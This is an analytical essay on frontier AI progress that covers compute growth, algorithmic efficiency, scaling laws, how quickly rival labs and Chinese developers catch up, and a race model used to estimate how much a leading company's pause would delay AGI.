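The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, or about 850 times as much as Chinchilla. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, while the chip performance a dollar buys rises only about 1.5-fold.

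Algorithmic efficiency rises when new methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Researchers multiply this gain by the growth in actual compute to get the growth in "effective compute".

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts it at about 1.6-fold for fixed data and model size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, suggests in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that it might be 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several estimates in between, including a much-cited one by Ho and colleagues from 2024, and adds its author's best guess.

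| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What it covers | Growth in effective compute, with fivefold growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | Training methods, with data and model size fixed | 8× |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× (95% interval 1.5× to 64×) | Pretraining | 15× |
| Epoch AI author's guess | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | All training | 50× |
| MIRI | 60× | Least compute with which any model reaches a given level | 300× |

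*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates an efficiency gain of about threefold a year, but bases it on the prices of running open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is a different kind of efficiency from the one Ho measured, and the agreement between the two figures may be a coincidence.

Estimates of efficiency gains are poor partly because there is so little data. Developers often don't publish their training compute, so a trend line may rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that one comparison to a full year gives an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times. That figure is not credible, but some of the less extreme estimates come from the same method.

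Some of the measured efficiency also comes from better data, which developers may produce with a larger model. An early example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation. It greatly reduces the compute needed to catch up, but it doesn't help a developer surpass the best existing model in the same way. MIRI's figure is therefore more relevant to how much compute a rival needs to catch up than to how fast the best models improve.

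A deeper problem with multiplying the two rates is that some new methods save more compute in larger training runs. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. A company that scales up an existing transformer will seem to have become more efficient, even if its researchers have discovered nothing. Part of the efficiency gain therefore comes from buying more chips, and efficiency would improve more slowly if compute stopped growing.

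I think 15-fold growth a year in effective compute is a reasonable low-to-middle estimate. Under the corrected formula, halving the removable part of the loss takes about 49 times the compute. Effective compute would grow that much in about 17 months at 15-fold a year, compared with 29 months if methods didn't improve and growth were only fivefold a year.

### Reinforcement learning and time to think

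Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, developers have also used compute for more reinforcement learning and for more reasoning before each answer. Epoch AI finds that its index of frontier capability has since risen by 14 points a year, while models without such reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. The difference probably overstates the benefit of these methods, because developers moved their best work to reasoning models.

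The Epoch AI review cites Ho and Berg's estimate that early reasoning models were about ten times as efficient as their predecessors on difficult science and mathematics tests. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would need nearly a year and a half to get the same benefit from additional compute. But the gain might be a single jump, with much smaller returns from further reinforcement learning. Companies don't publish enough about the compute they use after pretraining for outsiders to fit a reliable trend. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training methods become three times as efficient each year, but gave no reasoning for the number.

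Researchers know more about the returns to computing at the time of use. The simplest method is to let a model try a problem repeatedly and keep an answer that passes a check. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed 99.4% of the time. In practice, attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, so the benefit is smaller. Shah and colleagues cite a study of programming problems in which results improved by a similar amount each time the number of attempts was multiplied by a given factor. In another study they cite, game-playing systems could smoothly substitute computing during play for computing during training.

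These gains depend on being able to recognize a correct answer. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof, but if a model generates a hundred research proposals, someone still has to read and judge them. This fits METR's finding that models do much better on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks that need judgment. A company also has to pay for each long chain of reasoning, which helps with only one problem, whereas it pays to train a model once and spreads the expense over all its users.

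A new way to use compute can also make progress come sooner without speeding up the trend. Todd notes that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Anthropic may have made an unusually big increase in training compute that it can't repeat at the same pace.

### What a rival can buy and what it has to discover

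Chips are the most general of the inputs, because any company with enough money can buy or rent them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading developers. But most companies can't afford enough of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. So only a few very rich companies, and perhaps some governments, can obtain the inputs.

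The basic methods are public. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the scaling laws in 2020, and DeepMind researchers later published a correction. But a developer still has to work out the constants for its own models. Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of their constants depended on how they split text into tokens and had no fundamental meaning. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) explains that fitting the full formula is expensive because it requires good results from training runs at many combinations of model size and data. A newcomer can copy the formula but lacks the measurements that a leading developer has collected over years.

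Other knowledge is harder to get because it comes only from large experiments. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (Epoch AI). A company that has run the large experiments knows which ideas to ignore. It rarely publishes its failures, so each competitor may have to pay to repeat them. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it credited the gains it could identify to human research and kept the details secret.

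Employees take some of this knowledge with them when they change jobs. Dario Amodei, now at Anthropic, co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper while he was at OpenAI. Departing employees can't legally take code or trade secrets, but knowing that an approach worked, or that six months of work on it failed, may be nearly as useful.

Training data have also become more private. Early language models learned mostly from web pages that anyone could collect. Reinforcement learning requires environments, which are tasks with a checker attached, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and environments. Part of that money goes to outside suppliers, which a rival could also hire, though it might not get the same data. Surge AI, which sells training data, has passed $1 billion in revenue. Records of what users asked, and whether they accepted the result, are harder to transfer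 because a company gets them from its own users.

Competitors can benefit from some of the work that went into a finished model by training on its answers. This helps explain why Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by only about four months on average since January 2026.

The premise about inputs is therefore mostly right. Competent, wealthy rivals appear able to rediscover a company's private inputs, and no evidence suggests that one company holds a secret nobody else could find. But rivals may catch up quickly partly because they have a leader to copy, so a short lag doesn't show how quickly they would find the next method themselves.

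### Why Google DeepMind expects the current approach to continue

All of this helps rivals only if the approach they are copying keeps working. In 2025, Shah and colleagues explained why Google DeepMind plans as if it will. They define the current paradigm as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capabilities, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. They assume this will remain the dominant way to make AI more capable for the foreseeable future, and they focus on the years to 2030.

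It could fail if progress slows to a crawl before AI becomes dangerously capable, or if a different paradigm takes over. They argue against the first possibility on the grounds that compute, data and better algorithms have long driven progress, that all three could plausibly keep growing at similar rates for five years, and that it would be surprising if they suddenly stopped producing better systems.

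They argue against a new paradigm mainly on the basis of incentives. Companies have bought chips and trained staff for the existing approach, an unproven alternative would take longer to pay off, and switching could leave expensive equipment idle. They also know of no alternative that comes close to matching the existing approach. They accept that rising costs also give companies a reason to seek an alternative, because the more a training run costs, the more a cheaper approach would be worth.

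The argument about incentives is weaker than it looks, because investment can keep an approach dominant after it has stopped being the best one. Continued dominance therefore doesn't guarantee continued progress. The paper also defines the paradigm very broadly. Its two examples of something outside the paradigm are systems that make little use of learning and computer emulations of human brains. Reasoning models count as a continuation, even though they changed how developers train and use AI. Someone who thinks language models are a dead end could correctly predict a new kind of learning system without contradicting DeepMind.

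So far the assumption has held up well. DeepMind expected that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would be technically feasible by 2030 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. Grok 4, released in mid-2025, used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, which is almost exactly fourfold growth a year. The capability trends also continued through 2026. But training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips for ever, and Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year.

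DeepMind is an interested party, since its parent company has invested heavily in this approach. But the paper uses the assumption of continued progress to decide which safety problems to prepare for, and it makes sense to prepare for that progress even if you aren't sure it will happen. The paper notes that its safety plans would become less relevant if progress stalled, but that the danger would shrink too.

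### Whether a fitted curve can be trusted

A scaling law describes training runs that researchers have already done. Nobody has derived it from a deeper theory that would predict where it stops holding, so it might fail at the next scale. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that Hoffmann's formula fits the original data well when fitted to all of it. But when fitted to smaller runs, the formula predicted larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute widened. Hoffmann and colleagues had also noticed that the best line through their smallest runs had a different slope from the best line through their largest.

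Errors in these constants can mislead developers across the field. For two years, developers built models that were too large for their training data, partly because they followed the 2020 results.

However, the general pattern has held outside the conditions in which it was found. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applied the same formula to models that refine many tokens at once instead of writing them one after another. The exponents were similar, although these models needed two to seven times as much data for the best result. Hoffmann's team found much the same balance between model size and data when they trained on computer code. They also predicted the right size for Chinchilla from much smaller models before they built it.

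I think the best reply is that short forecasts don't require scaling laws to be laws of nature. Developers can refit the curve with each generation of models, and with compute growing fivefold a year, a one-year forecast goes only modestly beyond the data. The objection is much stronger against a nine-year forecast, which assumes that the same relationship will hold while compute grows about two-millionfold. Even if pretraining stops following the curve, developers may find another way to turn compute into ability, as they did with reasoning models in 2024, but no scaling law predicts that they will.

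## How much would be lost if the leading company stopped

The company in second place has usually been close behind. Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the top spot, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

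If the runner-up kept going at the same speed, losing the leader would delay AGI by a few weeks or months. But the runner-up might slow down without a leader to learn from, and that slowdown is much harder to measure.

### How often the lead passes between companies

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes Epoch AI's finding as the lead changing hands 17 times, but many of those changes were a company's new model replacing its own older one. For example, OpenAI set four records in a row between December 2025 and April 2026. In Epoch's list of record-setting models, the lead passed between companies eight times up to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or nine times including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June.

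Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the lead since GPT-4 came out. By the dates in that list, OpenAI was ahead for about 80% of the time between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5. Google led twice, once for about two weeks and once for about three.

Some of the changes in which model leads are too small to trust. ProPakistani (2026) reported in June that Epoch AI had Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's July edition put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and a later edition put Fable 5 ahead by 0.8. Epoch recalculates old scores when it adds benchmarks and models, and each score is uncertain by several points. It says that several of the leads would have lasted moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

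The same list gives a rough idea of how much OpenAI's absence would have delayed progress. If we remove OpenAI's models and leave everything else unchanged, the delay for each score is the time until another company passed it, as shown in the table.

| OpenAI model | Released | First model from another company to pass it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 12 months |
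| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 3 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 6 weeks |

The seven-month figure for o3 is probably too high, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after three months, well inside the margin of error. Deleting Anthropic's models would have mattered less, because OpenAI overtook Claude 3 Opus after 40 days and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 84.

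These waits leave out models that a company kept to itself or gave to only a few customers. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but restricted access, and Epoch has no official score for it. If outside estimates of about 161 are right, Anthropic was ahead for the two weeks before GPT-5.5 Pro came out. A bigger problem is that the rivals in the table could study OpenAI's models the whole time, and might have taken longer to reach the same scores without them.

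### How far behind open-weight and Chinese developers are

Developers further back would matter more if several leaders stopped. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average 8 ECI points behind the best closed model (90% interval 7 to 11), which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was about four months, up from an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

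Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, but estimates of the Chinese lag are often longer than those for open-weight models as a whole. Epoch AI puts the Chinese lag at an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, and every model to top the index in that time was American. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute found that model and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

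The American and British agencies disagree about whether the gap is growing as well as how large it is. CAISI thinks it is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and that the independent Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady gap. However, CAISI's use of private tests is a good reason for its longer lag. DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but in CAISI's private tests it was closer to the older GPT-5. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. The lags of six to eight months are therefore more believable than the shortest estimates.

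Other sources report hardly any gap. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index, which concluded that the difference in performance had "effectively closed" and put the lead of Anthropic's top model at 2.7% in March. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's model (Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*).

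### Points and months

A developer can be 3% behind and eight months behind at once, because these are different measurements. A lag in points is the difference between two scores on the same day. A lag in time is how long ago the leader had the score that the follower has now. To convert one into the other, we need to know how fast the leader is improving:

lag in time = lag in points / leader's gain in points per unit of time

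At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a gap of 8 points is about seven months. At 6 points a year, the pace of models without long reasoning, it would be 16 months. So if the frontier speeds up, a follower that stays 8 points behind trails by fewer months.

Seven months is longer than the four that Epoch reports for the same 8 points, mostly because Epoch counts an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader unless the leader was significantly better. If Epoch required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score, the lag would be six months. The conversion also assumes that the frontier moves smoothly, but it moves in jumps when companies release models.

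Percentage differences between scores can be even more misleading. LiveBench caps scores at 100, so strong models' scores can't differ by much. DeepSeek's score was 3% lower than Anthropic's, but DeepSeek fell 18.9 points short of the maximum and Anthropic fell 16.6 points short, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14% larger.

The lag can also be measured in time, either backward or forward. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), does both in an analysis of Moonshot's Kimi K3. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it was at the level the American frontier had reached 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. The forward estimate projects when Chinese models will match Mythos Preview. The trend for all Chinese developers would do so in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, while Moonshot's steeper trend would take about eight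 and a half months from the announcement.

We need the forward-looking lag to estimate the replacement delay, because it measures how long a rival will take to reach the leader's current level. It is less certain than the backward-looking lag because it requires a forecast. scaling01 used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, and Epoch AI later gave it 157.3. The higher score doesn't change the backward-looking lag, because both scores fall between the same two OpenAI models, but it would probably make the predicted catch-up date earlier.

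### Calculating the replacement delay

Three numbers are enough for a simple estimate:

arrival without the leader = (T + g) / (1 − s)

- T is the number of months until AGI at today's pace, if the leader carries on.
- g is the runner-up's lag in months.
- s is the fraction by which losing the leader slows everyone else.

To illustrate the formula with assumed values, suppose AGI is 36 months away, the runner-up is 2 months behind the leader, and losing the leader slows the others by 10%. The runner-up would need 38 months at today's pace. At 90% of that pace, it would need 38/0.9, or about 42 months, so the replacement delay would be about 6 months. If the others slowed by 30%, the runner-up would need 38/0.7, or about 54 months, and the delay would be about 18 months.

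| Runner-up's lag | Delay if others don't slow down | Delay if others slow by 10% | Delay if others slow by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 21 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 13 months | 27 months |

Doubling the lag from two months to four adds two or three months to the delay. Tripling the slowdown from 10% to 30% adds a year or more. The slowdown adds more because it affects every month until AGI arrives, while the runner-up makes up the lag only once.

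The slowdown matters less if AGI is close. If AGI is 12 months away, the lag and a 10% slowdown together delay it by under 4 months, and more than half of that comes from the lag. If AGI is ten years away, the delay is nearly 16 months, and most of it comes from the slowdown.

The formula also assumes that the slowdown is permanent, which is pessimistic if rivals can learn to do the leader's work. If they slowed by 30% for one year and then recovered, they would lose 3.6 months of progress, and the total delay would be 5.6 months instead of 18. If rivals instead went 5% faster because they hired the leader's staff, rented its chips and took over its customers, the delay would be less than a week.

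We can't estimate s from any of the lags in this section, because a rival two months behind could have found its methods independently or copied nearly all of them.

### How methods spread

Published papers were once the main way AI developers learned each other's methods. Google researchers published the design of the transformer in 2017, and every leading developer builds on it. Companies now publish far less about how they train their newest models, so if the leading company stopped today, other developers would lose fewer papers than they would have in 2017.

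Staff who leave a company can also build a rival to it. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and three years later it took the ECI record from OpenAI. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer founded in 2025, released its first two large models in July 2026. The better one matched GPT-5's score, according to Epoch AI's list, so the company was about 11 months behind the frontier less than two years after its founding. If a leading company closed, its staff would all need work at once, and by hiring them, rivals could learn more from the company in a few months than they had in years. This wouldn't happen if the staff agreed with the reasons for stopping and stayed out of the field.

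Open weights let others build on a trained model without paying to train it. The programming company Cursor made its own coding model from a Chinese open-weight one, The Decoder reports. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so at least that level of capability would remain if any company stopped. Open-weight models are less useful for advancing the frontier, since the best ones are months behind it.

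A developer can also train on a rival's outputs, or use the rival's model to judge the answers of its own. Anthropic says it has traced large-scale attempts at this to Chinese companies, but scaling01 acknowledges that nobody outside those companies knows how much it helped. Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, even though American companies have more computing power. These methods may be part of the reason, but catching up may also be easier than leading, and developers can train specifically for the skills that a public index tests.

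We may soon have better evidence about this channel. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine, as American companies guard their models' outputs and Chinese developers find it harder to rent chips. If the lag grows, access to American models probably helped Chinese developers, but it will be hard to say how much because renting chips is becoming harder at the same time.

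The last channel is the knowledge that something is possible. A company that has seen a rival succeed knows which direction is worth spending on, even if the rival has explained nothing. No company can keep this knowledge secret once it releases a product, or take it back later. So if the leader stopped, only the discoveries it hadn't made yet would be lost.

### How DeepSeek matched o1

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 in December. It said that it had trained them with reinforcement learning and that they performed better when they reasoned for longer. But it hid the raw reasoning from users and didn't publish the details of the training.

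The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with weights that anyone could download and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. That was 130 days after rivals first saw, in September 2024, that the approach worked. September is a better starting point than the release of the full o1, because R1 followed that by 34 days, which made it look as if DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's best model in a month.

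| Model | Developer | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | Alibaba | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 |

In these figures from Epoch AI, R1 beat the models that OpenAI had released in September but not the full o1. The 90% intervals for o1 and R1 don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. Qwen3 Thinking was the first Chinese model to pass o1, and by then OpenAI had released o3. R1 did better in Stanford's AI Index, where it briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, according to Business Today.

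R1 is good evidence that a method can spread without its inventor's help. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1, built on V3, scored 6.6 points more. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't train on it, although it may have learned from OpenAI's visible answers. Once DeepSeek published its account of R1, companies that knew nothing about OpenAI's method could start from that.

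Google had a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, by January 2025, and Anthropic released its own, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February. Including DeepSeek, at least three companies besides OpenAI had reasoning models within six months of o1-preview.

What this implies for s depends on what those companies were doing before September 2024. If they were already training models to reason, the world would have had reasoning models at about the same time without OpenAI. If they started because of o1, OpenAI brought the method forward by however long the next company would have taken to think of it and risk money on it, which could have been years. Four to six months is a short time to plan, train and release a model, so some of them had probably begun earlier, but we can't be sure from the dates alone.

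### Whether AGI needs an ecosystem or a leader

One argument that the slowdown would be small starts from how much a leading company depends on others. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm*, a May 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the scenario *AI 2027* for imagining a leader with almost unlimited money and few outside constraints. The essay argues that a leading company needs investors to pay for its growth, cloud companies and chipmakers to supply its computing power, and other businesses to turn its models into useful products. Serving those businesses also uses computing power, which leaves less for research.

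The essay is about how much power one company could gather, and doesn't claim that rivals could replace the leader. But its description of the industry supports that claim to some extent. If OpenAI closed, its investors would still have money, its cloud suppliers would still have data centres full of chips, and its customers would still want a model. Most of them would presumably go to Anthropic or Google, and this would offset part of the slowdown. (They might also lose confidence in the whole industry.)

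A commenter on the essay replied that ChatGPT hadn't needed an ecosystem, only a well-funded startup with good researchers. If breakthroughs happen that way, investors and suppliers can't replace a leader. They can pay another company to try, but that company may be good only at following.

There is evidence that money and chips are not enough to take the lead. Grok 4 came from the largest training run that Epoch knows of, yet it scored slightly below o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. Meta is one of the richest companies, but its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 in April 2025, when the record was 144.6. Kimi K3 did very well at programming, but in early results that scaling01 cites, it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath's mathematics problems. Some observers told NDTV that Kimi K3 shows Chinese companies no longer just copy American systems. That may well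 be true, but so far it has shown up in particular skills and not in the overall record.

The argument about followers is therefore strong for Chinese developers, and for Meta and xAI up to now, but weak for Anthropic and Google. Both have taken the record from OpenAI more than once, which a company can't do only by copying the record holder. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous best score by almost three points, about ten weeks of progress at the usual pace. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google stopped, the other two could still find new methods. If all three stopped, the remaining developers would have to lead for the first time, and s could be very large.

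If the leading company stopped in late 2026, a lag of six weeks to four months would fit the record since 2024. A slowdown of 0% to 20% among the other companies seems plausible, given how many methods the leaders have found or matched on their own, but this range is a judgement, not a measurement. If AGI is three years away, losing the leader would then delay it by six weeks to 14 months. With a two-month lag, the delay would reach ten years only if the loss slowed all the other companies by about three-quarters.

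## Why rivals would carry on, and whether that makes AGI inevitable

Anthropic and Google could probably replace OpenAI within months if they wanted to. The usual argument that they would want to has three premises: AGI is worth an enormous amount to whoever has it, several developers can build it, and each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. If all three are true, one company's restraint changes little, because the others carry on.

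The record since 2024 supports the premise about ability fairly well, at least for the three companies that have held the lead. The other two premises are about money and motives.

### What the companies stand to gain

OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, as Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Unnamed sources told Axios that it was close to $70 billion by late September 2026. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Annualized figures scale a recent period's sales up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company they are higher than its actual revenue over the past year.

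Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is more than five times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the spending pays for ordinary cloud services, but much of it is a bet on AI revenue that doesn't exist yet.

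A company doesn't have to win to profit. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn tens of billions of dollars while trading the lead. Because even third place is worth having, a desperate race to be first is less likely, but the others are more likely to carry on if one company stops.

The third premise seems to hold for a company that only wants profit. By continuing, it gains its rivals' customers if they stop and keeps its own if they don't. The premise is less secure for a company that believes a rushed AGI could kill everyone. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, pointed out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that winning the race is worth nothing if the resulting AGI destroys the winner.

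### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. It then chooses its level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

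Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

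s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with μ, because a team gains less by skimping on precautions when teams differ greatly in capability.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With full knowledge, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. A team with a small lead therefore takes few precautions. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1, so the largest possible difference in capability equals the advantage a team gets from dropping all its precautions.

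| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, which surprised the researchers. Today's developers have small leads and are closest to the last column, because they can see each other's benchmark scores within days of a release. Adding teams also usually raises the risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take safety risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

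We can't use the model to judge whether AGI is inevitable, because it assumes that someone always builds the AI and that no team can decline to race. But we can use its formulas to work out whether a team would want to join. With μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.4, four teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose a safety level of 0.625. A fifth team that stays out has an expected value of 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.375. If it joins, all five lower their safety to 0.5 and it wins one time in five. Its expected value is then 0.5 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.34, so it does better by staying out. If enmity is 0.8, joining is worth 0.09 and staying out 0.0625, so it joins. Joining becomes the better choice when enmity exceeds 5/9.

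So the third premise depends on how much a company would mind losing. A company that mainly wants somebody to build AGI safely has low enmity, and by this calculation it may do better to stay out. Joining would be justified only if it took more care than the other teams. In the model, this is impossible when the teams know nothing about capabilities, because they all choose the same level of safety.

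The model also leaves out other features of the real industry. In the model, finishing second earns a team nothing extra, while in the real industry it pays well. Readers of *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested adding a government regulator. They also noted that some safety work makes a system perform better, so skimping on that work would slow a team down. The model's teams also don't respond to warnings along the way. Leading developers paused parts of their work in the summer of 2026 with rivals close behind, which teams in the model would have no reason to do.

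### Whether China is racing to AGI

Governments are probably more hostile to each other than companies are. A race between governments could also make war between great powers more likely, according to *AI race*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Americans who say that stopping would be pointless often mean that China would carry on.

Some Chinese companies are aiming for AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that it was his company's primary objective. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the Chinese state is also putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes.

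China's best-known AI programme is about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and sets no date for AGI. CNAS (2021), a think tank in Washington, suggested that countries may be racing to adopt AI across their industries, and compared this race with industrialization. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7% in Russia. A government that wanted to avoid falling behind as Russia did would want its industries to use AI whether or not it believed in AGI.

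Neither companies' stated goals nor a public plan for adoption is conclusive evidence of China's intentions. Companies may announce ambitious goals to attract staff and investors, and China could publicly plan for adoption while quietly trying to build AGI. But Chinese developers keep releasing strong models, so they would very likely carry on if an American company stopped. They trail by about six to eight months and have less computing power, so Anthropic or Google would fill the gap faster. China's intentions therefore matter little unless all the American companies consider stopping, in which case they matter a great deal.

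Fear of a foreign rival has driven AI spending before. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration put a billion dollars into its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it worried that Japan would dominate AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, notes that the programme failed to meet its goals. Competition between countries can bring money and urgency to AI research, but it doesn't guarantee that the methods will work.

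The fear of a rival can also be mistaken. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they thought Germany might build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that the German programme was nowhere near one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Nearly all his colleagues stayed. The project continued without the rival that had prompted it, and the United States tested a bomb the following July.

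### Inventions that several people made

The history of invention partly supports the idea that rivals will find whatever the leader would have found. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. They argued that inventors combine things their culture already has, so once a society has boats and steam engines, someone will build a steamboat.

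Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery is the normal pattern, and that many discoveries look unique only because other researchers gave up after learning that someone had beaten them. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four.

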